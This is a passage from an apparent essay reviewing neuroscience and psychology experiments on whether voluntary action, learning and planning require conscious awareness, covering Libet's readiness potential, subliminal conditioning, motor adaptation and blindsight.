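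When people had not planned the flick, the potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The brain activity therefore began about 350 milliseconds before the urge. To check how accurately people timed events with the clock, the researchers gave them weak shocks at random moments, which people placed about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for that error widens the gap to 400 milliseconds. Libet (1999) reports in *Do We Have Free Will?* that the order was the same in every set of 40 flicks from all nine participants.

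Libet concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, but he thought conscious will could still stop them. A movement can't be stopped in the last 50 milliseconds before the muscle contracts, which leaves a person who notices the urge about 100 milliseconds to veto it. Some participants told him they had done this, but he had no recordings of the vetoed urges because his equipment saved data only when a muscle contracted. He did show that people who had prepared to move at a set time could cancel the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand.

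If the urge to move has unconscious origins, the veto might too. Libet answered that no experiment had ruled out a veto without unconscious preparation. This answer is weak because he also held that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce any awareness. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, add that a readiness potential also comes before decisions to cancel. They also cite an estimate that people can no longer cancel a movement in its last 200 milliseconds, which would leave no time for a veto after the urge becomes conscious. But people in that experiment were reacting to a stop signal, so the 200 milliseconds include their reaction time. Someone who changes their mind without a signal might be able to stop a little later.

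### Decoded choices and borrowed actions

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and two colleagues found a gap of seconds rather than milliseconds. People in a brain scanner pressed a left or a right button whenever they liked, and reported which letter in a changing series was on the screen when they decided. A computer program trained on the scans could use brain activity from up to about seven seconds before the reported decision to predict which button a person would press.

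The program was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A prediction this weak suggests a leaning towards one button rather than a settled choice. Some of the program's accuracy may also come from information about earlier choices, because people asked to choose freely tend to avoid repeating themselves. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska found that a program could do about as well using only a person's previous choices.

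Wegner's doubts about conscious will, which epiphenomenalists cite, rest partly on cases in which people feel they have done something that somebody else did. In a 1999 experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people together moved a board that controlled a cursor over a picture of small objects. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The real participant heard the object's name through headphones. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they heard the name between one and five seconds before the stop than if they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

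The experiment shows that the feeling of having caused something can be wrong. But the other person stopped the cursor, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when someone intends to stop and then does.

### What the inference assumes

Many people have drawn a stronger conclusion than Libet did. If the brain has already decided by the time a person becomes conscious of deciding, they argue, the conscious intention is idle, and the feeling of having chosen is an illusion. The argument depends on three assumptions about the experiment:

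- The start of the readiness potential marks a decision to move.
- People can report accurately when they first intended to move.
- A wrist flick at an arbitrary moment is a fair sample of voluntary action.

Libet defended the last of these by comparing his work with the measurement of the electron's charge, which physicists made in one apparatus and apply to all electrons. But it is much less clear that all actions are alike in the way electrons are.

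### A ramp without an early decision

The first assumption has come under the most pressure, because averaging backwards from a movement can produce a slow ramp even if nothing was decided early. A game with a coin shows how. The player tosses once a second, gains a point for heads, loses one for tails, and presses a button on reaching three points. Consider only the games in which the press comes on the seventh toss. There are nine ways for this to happen, because the last two tosses must be heads and the first five can be any order of three heads and two tails, except one that starts with three heads. These are the average scores in those nine games:

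| Seconds before the press | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average rises slowly and then steeply, much as the readiness potential does, but a single game need not look like this. In one of the nine, the score was −2 five seconds before the press. In two others it was already 2 at that point and then fell back. Across all possible runs of seven tosses, whether or not they led to a press, the average score is zero throughout. The ramp appears only because the average is taken over games that ended in a press, working backwards from the press.

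Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the brain does something similar when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In their model, the level of activity *x* changes over a short time *dt* by

*dx* = (*I* − *kx*)*dt* + *c*ξ√*dt*

Here *I* is a steady push that comes from the instruction to move sooner or later, *k* is a leak that pulls the activity back down, and the last term is random noise of size *c*. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. The published values are 0.11 for *I*, 0.5 for *k*, 0.1 for *c* and 0.298 for the threshold. Without noise, *x* would rise to 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22 and stay there, so the person would never move. With noise, *x* typically strays about 0.1 to either side of that level, so it reaches the threshold within seconds, at an unpredictable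 moment.

Schurger and his co-workers chose these values to match how long people waited before moving, and the same values then reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also predicted that, if activity drifts up and down all the time, people asked to press as soon as they hear a sudden click should respond fastest when their activity happens to be near the threshold. The EEG before the click was indeed more negative when people responded fast than when they responded slowly, though they could not predict the click. On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the press, close to when people report the urge. The researchers said that the potential could reflect such fluctuations, but that they had not proved it does.

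### What the readiness potential reflects

Some findings suggest that the brain is preparing for the movement after all. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared skips that people chose to make while waiting for a target to appear with skips they made on instruction. EEG recordings became more similar across trials as a skip approached, especially when people had chosen the moment themselves. That looks like a consistent process of preparation. The model can reproduce the result if its noise shrinks over time, but that assumption was added to fit the result, so the match supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

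Newer recordings also link the readiness potential to the particular movement. In *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, 28 people bent an elbow when they chose, and the potential was larger when the load was heavier. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, conclude from 36 people's button presses that it reflects what people expect the press to produce. But Ody, Kircher and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Effects of Self‐Initiated, Externally Triggered, and Passive Movements on Action‐Outcome Processing*, found no significant difference between the potential before people pressed a button themselves and the potential before a device moved their finger for them, so part of it may come from waiting for something to happen. The potential probably has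 several sources, some of which the simplest accumulator model leaves out. Still, people can prepare for a heavy load or expect a sound without having decided when to move.

Brain activity that lets researchers predict a movement before it happens would be evidence of an early decision. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports such predictions several seconds ahead. However, *Predict or classify* (2016) warns that lining recordings up with an event can make a program seem to predict it. A fairer test also includes stretches of recording that do not end in a movement. In one experiment, fifteen people watched a slideshow that advanced either when they pressed a button or automatically. The usual slow ramp in EEG activity came before their button presses, but a program trained on their EEG could barely tell the two kinds of trial apart until about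 a tenth of a second before the slide changed. The activity of individual neurons, which EEG cannot separate, could still reflect an early decision.

In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked participants to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If participants heard a tone, they had to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. If people become aware of preparing after the readiness potential starts, the potential should be larger before a "yes" than before a "no". But the EEG before the tone was the same for both answers. A clear readiness potential came before the tone only when people were so close to moving that they pressed the key anyway. The best-fitting of the simulated models combined the random accumulator with reports based on whether activity rose or fell just after the tone. If that model is right, people may work out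 their answer partly after they are asked.

### When people felt the urge

There are also doubts about the reported times. Libet's check with shocks showed that people can time a sensation on the skin fairly well, but they have no outside event to compare an urge with. In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press. The beep came after the decision, so it cannot have changed when they decided. People therefore seem to estimate the time partly from what happens afterwards.

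Asking people at random moments whether they already intend to move gives quite different times for the intention, often one to two seconds before the movement, which could put it before the readiness potential. But Gavenas and colleagues point out that the question itself may disturb the process, and that people need time to answer it. The sequence Libet found therefore depends partly on how researchers ask about the intention.

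### Choices that matter

Nothing depended on when Libet's participants moved their wrists. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared inconsequential choices with consequential ones. Eighteen people saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. In some blocks, the chosen charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 whichever key people pressed. When the choice mattered, people took 2.3 seconds on average, and 91 per cent of their choices matched the preferences they had stated earlier. When it did not, they took 1.0 second on average, and 52 per cent of their choices matched.

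Maoz and colleagues found a readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but no reliable one before the consequential presses. They had predicted this from the accumulator model, because a person's preferences, not random noise, should push a consequential choice towards the threshold. The evidence for a complete absence was moderate, and 5 of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope in the EEG before consequential choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. A missing potential doesn't show that consciousness made the choice, because other unconscious activity might have made it. But it does make it hard to treat the potential as a general sign that the brain is making a decision.

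*To jump or not to jump* (2018) seems to point the other way. Two experienced cliff divers showed a readiness potential before high-stakes bungee jumps of 192 metres, much like the one before they hopped off a one-metre block. But the divers had presumably decided to jump before they reached the edge and, like Libet's participants, had only to choose the exact moment. The potential may accompany choosing when to act rather than what to do.

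### Early causes and late intentions

Even if all three assumptions are true, and the brain starts every voluntary movement before the person is aware of intending it, the intention could still cause the movement. In a row of falling dominoes, the first knocks over the second, and the second still knocks over the third. Similarly, the readiness potential might produce the urge, and the urge might produce the flick. Or the potential might produce both separately, as in the epiphenomenalists' diagram. The two arrangements can have exactly the same timing, so measuring the timing cannot distinguish them. Anyone who thinks intentions are brain activity will expect them to have earlier causes in the brain.

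The accumulator model does not settle the matter in favour of conscious intention either. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* asks what a decision to move "now" could still do if random fluctuations determine when activity reaches the threshold, and the answer may be very little. But the participants had already agreed to move at some point in the next few seconds, and *The performance of mind* stresses that they formed this conscious intention before the potential began. In the model, this intention corresponds to the push, *I*. If *I* were zero, activity would hover around zero and the person would rarely move, because the threshold is about three times as far from zero as the noise usually carries the activity. So the plan matters a great deal, but the model does not show whether the experience of planning contributes anything beyond the brain activity that goes with it.

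Even if the intention to move came too late to cause the movement, we could conclude little about other experiences. The urge to move arises in the last fraction of a second before an action, but the cook felt pain long before going to fetch the cloth. An epiphenomenalist who thinks the pain had no effect needs a different argument.

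## Whether learning requires awareness

The cook's pain, unlike the urge to flick a wrist, comes early enough to affect what the cook learns from the burn. Experimenters have tested whether people can learn from things they are unaware of. If people could easily do this, the awareness that normally goes with learning would look much less important.

People in a learning experiment can be unaware of different things. They may not see the cue, may see it without noticing what it predicts, or may not know which of their actions brings the reward. Some patients with brain damage are aware of everything during training but remember none of it afterwards. Much of the disagreement about whether learning requires awareness comes from treating these cases as the same.

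### Learning without a brain

In 1962, the biologist Adrian Horridge found that a headless cockroach can learn to keep its leg raised to avoid shocks. Researchers have since done much the same with rats. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes rats trained a day after surgeons cut the spinal cord high in the back, disconnecting the hind-leg nerves from the brain. As *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* explains, each rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. When one leg extends, an electrode on its paw touches salt water, completing a circuit that delivers a shock to a muscle that lifts the leg.

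One rat gets shocks that depend on the position of its leg, and a second rat gets shocks at the same moments, whatever its own leg is doing. According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, the first rat gradually holds its leg up for longer, but the second doesn't, although each shock makes its leg jerk too. The difference remains when both rats are later tested under the same conditions. So the spinal cord responds to the connection between the leg's position and the shock, as well as to the shock itself. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that rats that had no control over the shocks then fail to learn even when they are given control, and that this impairment lasts for more than a day.

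Working with mice, Aya Takeoka and her colleagues have begun to identify the cells involved. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes two groups of spinal neurons, one necessary for learning a new leg position and the other for recalling it. The mice reached the safe position faster on the second day of training than on the first. Exciting the recall neurons increased that speed by a further 80 per cent, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

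Box jellyfish have no central brain either. They have four small clusters of nerve cells and eyes, called rhopalia, around the edge of the bell. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that one of these clusters learned after five training sessions. The researchers showed it an obstacle together with a signal like that of a collision, and it came to respond to the sight alone. It did not learn when they presented the two separately.

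We can't directly test whether a rat's spinal cord is aware of anything, but people with complete spinal injuries feel nothing in their legs, so the rat probably doesn't either. These experiments are good evidence that learning from consequences doesn't in itself require awareness. They don't show that people learn in the same way, since a human brain may use different circuits for this kind of learning.

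### Blinking before a puff of air

If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, a silent gap separates the two, so the brain has to retain some trace of the tone.

In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire had volunteers watch a silent film while they heard two sounds, one of which was followed by a puff of air to the eye. Afterwards the volunteers answered true-or-false questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. In delay conditioning, where the sound continued until the puff, people learned to blink at the right sound whether or not they could answer the questions. In trace conditioning, where a gap of half a second or a second separated the sound from the puff, only people who could answer them learned. Four patients with amnesia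 learned in delay conditioning but not in trace conditioning. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning needs awareness and delay conditioning doesn't.

Research on animals casts doubt on the first half of this conclusion. In 2003, Kotani, Kawahara and Kirino reported that guinea pigs that had lost the use of the cortex and hippocampus could still learn to blink when a short gap separated the two stimuli. Learning across a gap therefore doesn't always require those structures, let alone awareness. Perhaps the brainstem and cerebellum can bridge a short gap but not the longer ones that Clark and Squire used.

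The second half is also in dispute, and *In the Blink of an Eye* lists Peter Lovibond and David Shanks among its opponents. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* reports an experiment with 166 people that disguised the relation between cue and puff so that fewer of them would notice it. Awareness of the relation was closely associated with blinking in both the delay and the trace version. This is the larger and more direct test, though the association doesn't show whether awareness caused the blinking or the blinking caused awareness.

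A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, 11 people learned to blink at a tone while doing memory tasks, and none reported anything about the timing of the tone and the puff of air. But the researchers asked only one open question, at the end, and three people said they had noticed that the tone and puff sometimes came together. People doing the memory tasks also blinked at the tone about 14 per cent less than people watching a film, so attention seems to help.

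Pierre Perruchet found better evidence in 1985. A puff of air followed the tone on a random half of the trials. After several tones in a row without a puff, people expected one more but blinked less. After several puffs in a row, they expected one less but blinked more. Blinking therefore can't simply follow from conscious expectation. Critics reply that recent puffs may make people more prone to blink without any learning about the tone. Perruchet's volunteers also knew that tones and puffs went together, so his result doesn't show that people can learn the relation without noticing it.

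### Fear of unseen pictures

Fear conditioning is closer to the cook's case because it involves pain. Researchers show a picture, follow it with a mild shock, and later measure whether the picture makes people sweat. In 1998, Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares did this with pictures of snakes and spiders, each followed so quickly by a masking image that people couldn't recognise it. People still sweated more at the pictures that had come before shocks. But they could also predict the shocks to some extent, so they may have had some idea of what they had seen, or noticed their own bodies reacting.

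In 2020, Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed the research on fear conditioning without awareness and found little convincing evidence for it. Many of the positive results came from studies with weak tests of awareness or incomplete reporting.

Brain damage can impair either learned fear or memory of the facts and leave the other intact. In 1995, Antoine Bechara and colleagues sounded a loud horn after showing slides of a particular colour. A patient with damage to both hippocampi learned to sweat at the colour but couldn't say afterwards which colour went with the horn. A patient with damage to both amygdalae, which are important for fear, could say which colour it was but didn't sweat. This shows that a person can learn a bodily reaction to a threat without forming a lasting memory of the facts. But the first patient saw the slides and heard the horn clearly, so the case doesn't show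 that fear can be learned without awareness at the time.

### Rewards for choosing unseen symbols

The best-known claim of complex learning without awareness concerns instrumental conditioning, in which people learn what to do from the results of their actions. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, showed twenty people abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds between masks. After each symbol, people chose to take a risk or play safe. Taking the risk won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and had no effect after a third. The researchers told people to follow their intuition.

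By the end, people chose correctly 63 per cent of the time and had won about £7.50 on average. They also preferred the winning symbols when they saw them unmasked. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked reward prediction errors, as it does when people can see the cues. To test awareness, the researchers flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they differed. People were right 48 per cent of the time, and their *d′* was 0.08.

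This test may have been too hard. Someone who can recognise a single masked symbol 63 per cent of the time would correctly say whether two symbols differ only about 53 per cent of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). They would give the right answer only if they got both symbols right or both wrong. The average score was 48 per cent, with a margin of about 3 points either way, so the test could barely have detected a sensitivity large enough to explain the learning. Pessiglione and colleagues themselves noted that people could learn consciously from tiny fragments of the flashing pattern.

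Other laboratories found the effect at first. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found it only when people were attending to the place where the cue appeared. Then Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, tested 29 people with pictures at four levels of visibility, offering larger rewards for the fainter pictures to keep people trying. They used the results to estimate how much somebody would learn if they couldn't tell the pictures apart at all, and found no evidence of learning.

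Lina Skora and her colleagues changed the test of awareness. After every choice, people had to say whether the masked symbol was symmetrical, the feature that distinguished the winning symbol from the losing one, and whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. The researchers excluded every trial on which people answered correctly with any confidence. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) reports a learning *d′* of 0.07 on the remaining trials, against roughly 0.7 in the original study. The Bayes factor was 0.27, which means the results were nearly four times as likely if there was no learning as if there was learning of about the original size.

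They also recorded heartbeats. The heart normally slows more after a loss than after a win. When people had seen the symbol, the gap between beats was about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win. When they had not seen it, the difference was about 1 millisecond. So the heartbeats also showed no sign that people had learned which symbol was bad without awareness, although there were too few trials with awareness to show reliable learning in people's choices.

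In the next experiment, people could see the symbols while they learned. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, report a *d′* of 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. When they then masked symbols that people had already learned, performance fell to chance. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people for 400 trials to take or refuse pictures of ice cream in response to a symbol, so that the responses became habits. Then they changed which ice creams were worth taking. When the symbols were visible, the 75 people analysed made more errors where the old habit was now wrong. When the symbols were masked, their responses were at chance and showed no sign of the habit.

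Three studies, including one that was preregistered, failed to replicate the original result. For masked symbols, the negative result now stands. However, Skora and colleagues discarded the trials on which the symbol made the strongest impression, so the remaining trials may have contained too little information for anyone to learn from, consciously or not. They reply that equally faint stimuli have supported simpler learning, such as linking a sight with a sound.

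They go further and say that consciousness supports instrumental behaviour entirely. Moncoucy and colleagues similarly list instrumental conditioning among the abilities that feelings make possible. Spinal rats are a problem for both claims, because they learn from the results of their own movements without the brain. A safer claim is that people don't learn to act on a cue when masking keeps them from being aware of it.

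### Rewards for unidentified brain activity

People can also learn without knowing which of their actions is rewarded. In a 1959 experiment by Ralph Hefferline and two colleagues, a thumb twitch too small for people to notice turned off an unpleasant noise. The twitches became more frequent, although people didn't know they were turning off the noise.

In 2011, Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues ran a more elaborate version using a brain scanner. They trained a program to recognise the activity that stripes at a particular angle produce in the visual cortex. Then, with no stripes on the screen, they asked people to enlarge a disc by somehow changing their brain activity, and paid them more for a larger disc. The disc grew as the activity came to resemble the pattern for the chosen angle. Over several days people got better at this, and afterwards they were better at seeing stripes at that angle.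 They couldn't say what the disc had measured or guess the angle better than chance.

In a 2016 experiment by Michal Ramot and colleagues, people didn't know there was anything to control. The researchers told 16 people that they were studying how the brain responds to rewards, and played them sounds that meant a win or no win. The sounds actually depended on the balance of activity between an area that responds to faces and one that responds to places. Ten of the 16 shifted the balance in the rewarded direction.

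The studies are small, and a single guess from each of ten people is a weak test of what they knew. Some people may have thought about things that happened to work without noticing the connection. Even so, the studies are fairly good evidence that people can learn from rewards without knowing what they are doing to earn them. The feedback was clear, unlike the masked symbols.

### Skill

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampi of a patient known as H.M. to try to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form any new memories of events. In a study published in 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he saw his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult because movements towards and away from the body look reversed. He practised on three days and made fewer errors each day, although he didn't remember having done the task before.

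H.M.'s case shows that skill can survive without memory of the practice. It doesn't show that awareness is unnecessary for acquiring the skill, since he could see the star and knew what he was trying to do while tracing it.

In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer came closer to separating awareness from adaptation. People moved a cursor to a target without seeing their hand, and the cursor travelled at 45 degrees to the hand's direction. The researchers told them to compensate by aiming at a neighbouring marker 45 degrees the other way. The cursor landed on the target immediately, but as people kept following the instruction, it began to miss by more and more.

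The forward model explains why. The brain predicted that the cursor would go to the marker, where the person aimed. The cursor went to the target instead, as the person wanted, but this was 45 degrees from the prediction. The brain treated the difference as an error and gradually turned the hand even further from the target. This unconscious adaptation interfered with a plan that people knew was right.

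In 2014, Jordan Taylor, Krakauer and Richard Ivry separated deliberate aiming from unintended adaptation by having people say where they were aiming before each reach. If someone aims 33 degrees to one side and their hand goes 45 degrees to that side, the remaining 12 degrees are unintended adaptation. People's aims changed quickly at first, while the unintended part grew slowly and steadily. Ryan Morehead and colleagues later made the cursor follow a fixed path whatever the hand did and told people to ignore it, but their hands still drifted. The existence of the unintended part isn't in serious doubt, although its size depends on how researchers measure it.

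Jason Stanley and Krakauer argued in 2013 that people read too much into such results, because real skill also depends on knowing facts. H.M. improved at tracing, but somebody had to tell him the task at each session. On this view, learning without awareness only makes a movement more precise, and people still need knowledge to choose the movement and start it. This seems right about the cook, who may get better at gripping a cloth without noticing how, but has to know that hot pans call for one. It leaves open whether that knowledge has to be conscious each time the cook uses it.

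### Sorting people afterwards

In many studies, researchers let everybody learn, test what they noticed, and then look for learning among the people who seem to have noticed nothing. This method can misclassify aware people as unaware by chance. Suppose that 100 people each answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the lesson, and that each knows enough to be right 60 per cent of the time. They will average 12 correct answers, but about 24 of them will score 10 or fewer by luck alone. A researcher who counts those 24 as unaware, because they did no better than guessing, will find that they learned as much as everybody else, even though they would average 12 if they took the test again.

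*Cueing distractors is effective when the incentive to suppress is high* shows how hard it can be to interpret results when people are sorted by whether they report awareness. Participants searched a screen for a shape while a distractor's colour signalled how much they could earn. Those who could describe the relation afterwards were 7.15 milliseconds slower when the colour signalled a high reward, and those who said they had noticed nothing were 4.11 milliseconds slower. The 28 people in the second group may have learned without awareness, or some may have noticed more than they reported.

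A better test is to change what people know and see whether learning changes. *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* did this for the same kind of task by telling only some people about the rewards. Only the people who were told were distracted more by the high-reward colour. A pooled analysis of earlier studies found a small effect without instructions, but a Bayesian version of the analysis favoured no effect.

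The rule for excluding aware participants can also decide the result. *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a large replication of a study in which people came to like cartoon characters that had appeared beside pleasant words and pictures. The effect appeared among people classed as unaware under the original study's rule, but not under the other planned rules.

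In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued generally against unconscious influences on decisions. They said a test of awareness should be reliable, cover the knowledge people actually used, come as soon as possible after the behaviour, and be sensitive enough to detect weak knowledge. They found that most of the famous results fail at least one of these criteria. In 1997, for example, Bechara and colleagues reported that people playing a card game began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, people could generally say which decks were better by the time they were choosing well.

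The same criticism applies to Arthur Reber's work on hidden rules, which began in the 1960s. His volunteers memorised strings of letters that followed a set of rules, and could later judge better than chance whether new strings followed them, though they couldn't state the rules. But they may have known that certain pairs of letters were common, which would be enough to sort many of the strings, and asking them to state the rules doesn't test for that knowledge.

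Newell and Shanks's standards would rule out many weak studies, but a test sensitive enough to catch all conscious knowledge may also pick up unconscious knowledge, as Micher and colleagues argue about forced choices. Questions asked during the task may also prompt people to look for a pattern. Skora and colleagues' trial-by-trial check meets most of the standards, and the cursor experiments don't rely on sorting people by awareness.

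### Which kinds of learning people manage unaware

| What is learned | What the learner is unaware of | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding up a leg, with the spinal cord cut | Probably the whole lesson | Shown in rats and mice |
| Adapting a reach to a turned cursor | The change in the movement | Shown |
| Tracing in a mirror, with amnesia | The earlier practice | Shown, but with awareness during practice |
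| Producing a rewarded pattern of brain activity | What earns the reward | Fairly good, from small studies |
| Blinking at a tone that overlaps the puff | The relation between them | Disputed |
| Sorting letter strings by hidden rules | The rules | Disputed |
| Fearing a masked picture | The picture | Disputed, and mostly weak |
| Blinking at a tone across a long gap | The relation between them | Not shown in people |
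| Choosing by a masked symbol | The symbol | Not shown, and the best studies find none |

Nobody has yet made a good case that people can learn new combinations of unseen cues, which unlimited associative learning would require. The better results in the table all come from learners who got a strong signal, such as a shock, a visible cursor or a clear reward, while the clearest failures come from cues too faint to see. Hiding a cue also weakens it, so these failures may be due as much to the weak cue as to the lack of awareness.

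## Whether planning requires awareness

The cook who fetches a cloth has learned that the handle burns and has also worked out what to do about it. This planning might require awareness in two ways. The cook might have to see the pan and the drawer consciously before making any plan that involves them, or might have to be conscious of the planning itself, for example by imagining the cloth round the handle. The first could be true without the second, because the cook might need to see the kitchen consciously and still have the plan simply come to mind, as a forgotten name does. Experiments with hidden words and pictures test whether a plan can start from things people haven't consciously seen, but they provide little evidence about whether the planning itself is conscious.

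### Using what one has not seen

In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby published a way to separate deliberate control from automatic influence, called process dissociation. Researchers have since used it with hidden words, as in the "referee" test of the workspace theory. In the inclusion condition, people should use the flashed word if they can. In the exclusion condition, they may use any word except that one. Let *C* be the probability that people recognise the word and can act on that knowledge, and *U* the probability that the word otherwise comes to mind automatically. Then people write the flashed word with these probabilities:

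inclusion = *C* + (1 − *C*)*U*

exclusion = (1 − *C*)*U*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *C*. Suppose people write "referee" 70 per cent of the time when told to use it and 10 per cent when told to avoid it. Then *C* is 60 per cent and *U* is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. If masking the word changes these figures to 40 and 30 per cent, *C* drops to 10 per cent and *U* is about 33 per cent. Suppose also that 20 per cent of people who saw no word would write "referee". People trying to avoid the masked word then use it more often than people who never saw it. Experimenters do find this pattern, so the masked word affects people even though they cannot use it to follow the instruction.

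People may still have glimpsed the masked word. In *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*, Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues (2014) had people rate how well they had seen the word after each attempt to avoid it, and concluded that they sometimes had weak experiences of it. Suppose a faint glimpse brings "referee" to mind 40 per cent of the time, and people realise in only a quarter of those cases that it was the flashed word. They will write it 40 per cent of the time when they should use it and 30 per cent when they should avoid it, the same invented figures as before. *C* therefore counts only the glimpses that people can act on. In a commentary on this experiment, Fisk and Haase (2015) add that any glimpse a measure of awareness misses could explain the result.

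The blindsight patient GY did a similar task in a 2008 experiment by Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey. Stripes appeared in the upper or lower part of his visual field, and he had to report the opposite location, saying "down" if they were up. He had no trouble in his sighted field, but in his blind field he tended to give the real location. Guessing would have made him right half the time, so he had information about the location but could not reverse it. He made more of these errors when the stripes had higher contrast. If he had seen the stripes faintly, higher contrast should have made the instruction easier to follow.

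This is better evidence than the masked words because it does not depend on a weak signal. *Consciousness doesn't do that*, an online summary of a paper by Michel, explains that masking may degrade a signal until it is useless, while blindsight leaves it fairly strong. It also describes how monkeys with blindsight learned to move their eyes to a hidden area in response to cues in their blind field. They apparently did not know the cue had appeared, since they kept searching for it after finding it. So a strong signal may be enough to learn a response without awareness, but not to follow a new rule about it. But GY is one patient, and his injury may have cut the signal off from the brain areas that apply rules as well as from awareness.

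Researchers have looked for the same split in macaques. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, a review that is agnostic about whether animals are conscious, describes a 2021 experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues. Monkeys earned a reward by looking at a circle that appeared on the left or right of a screen, just after a square flashed on the opposite side. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to use it and found the circle faster than without it. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People had shown the same reversal, depending on whether they were aware of the cue. The researchers inferred that monkeys too have both conscious and unconscious vision, but the shorter flash is also a much weaker signal.

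Unseen signals can sometimes trigger a learned rule. In 2008, Simon van Gaal and colleagues taught people that a certain symbol meant "don't respond". When the researchers masked the symbol so that people didn't consciously see it, they still responded more slowly after it, and it still produced activity in the frontal cortex. But they already knew the rule and had practised it with visible symbols, so the signal only had to set off something they had prepared, as with Hommel's prepared reflexes.

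These tasks involve little planning, since people only have to follow one rule. The main reason they support the claim that plans start from consciously seen information is that people who can't reverse an unseen location probably can't plan a route round an unseen object either.

### Obstacles that people do and do not notice

A more direct test would be to hide an obstacle and see whether people planned around it. Brain damage sometimes creates a similar situation. In 2009, Christopher Striemer, Craig Chapman and Melvyn Goodale reported that a patient's hand avoided obstacles in his blind field when he reached immediately, but not when he had to wait two seconds. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man, TN, who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides. He walked down a corridor without bumping into the boxes there, although he thought it was empty. Both patients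 avoided things they couldn't report seeing, but only as they came to them. Unlike the cook, neither had to choose between routes in advance.

In the maze experiments by da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, participants planned routes, and the researchers compared their reports of awareness with an ideal plan that includes only the obstacles worth the effort of keeping in mind. People's awareness matched this ideal better when the important obstacles were mostly on one side of the screen, probably because it is easier to attend to one side than to both. People whose awareness of an obstacle depended most on its neighbours also divided the maze most sharply into obstacles they noticed and obstacles they didn't. So attention seems to help determine both what people are aware of and what they plan with.

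The experiments don't show that people must be aware of an obstacle for it to affect their plan. People gave their reports after finishing the maze, so they may have been aware of an obstacle because they had planned around it. The researchers also did not test whether obstacles that people reported missing had still affected their routes, which would be the better test of whether people can plan using information they are not aware of.

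### Whether replay is conscious

Fleming and Michel argue that the trial runs in planning are mostly unconscious, partly because replay is so fast. If the cook experienced every run, images of open drawers and dropped pans would constantly compete with the sight of the kitchen. They make a similar argument about predictions in the visual cortex. People notice when an expected picture fails to appear, which would be difficult if predicting the picture looked like seeing it.

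Speed alone doesn't make something unconscious. People can pick out a named picture from a stream that shows a new one every 50 milliseconds or so, about as long as one step of replay. Replay might also reach awareness as a passing thought, such as "the drawer", rather than as an image, and such a thought would not make the cook think the drawer was open.

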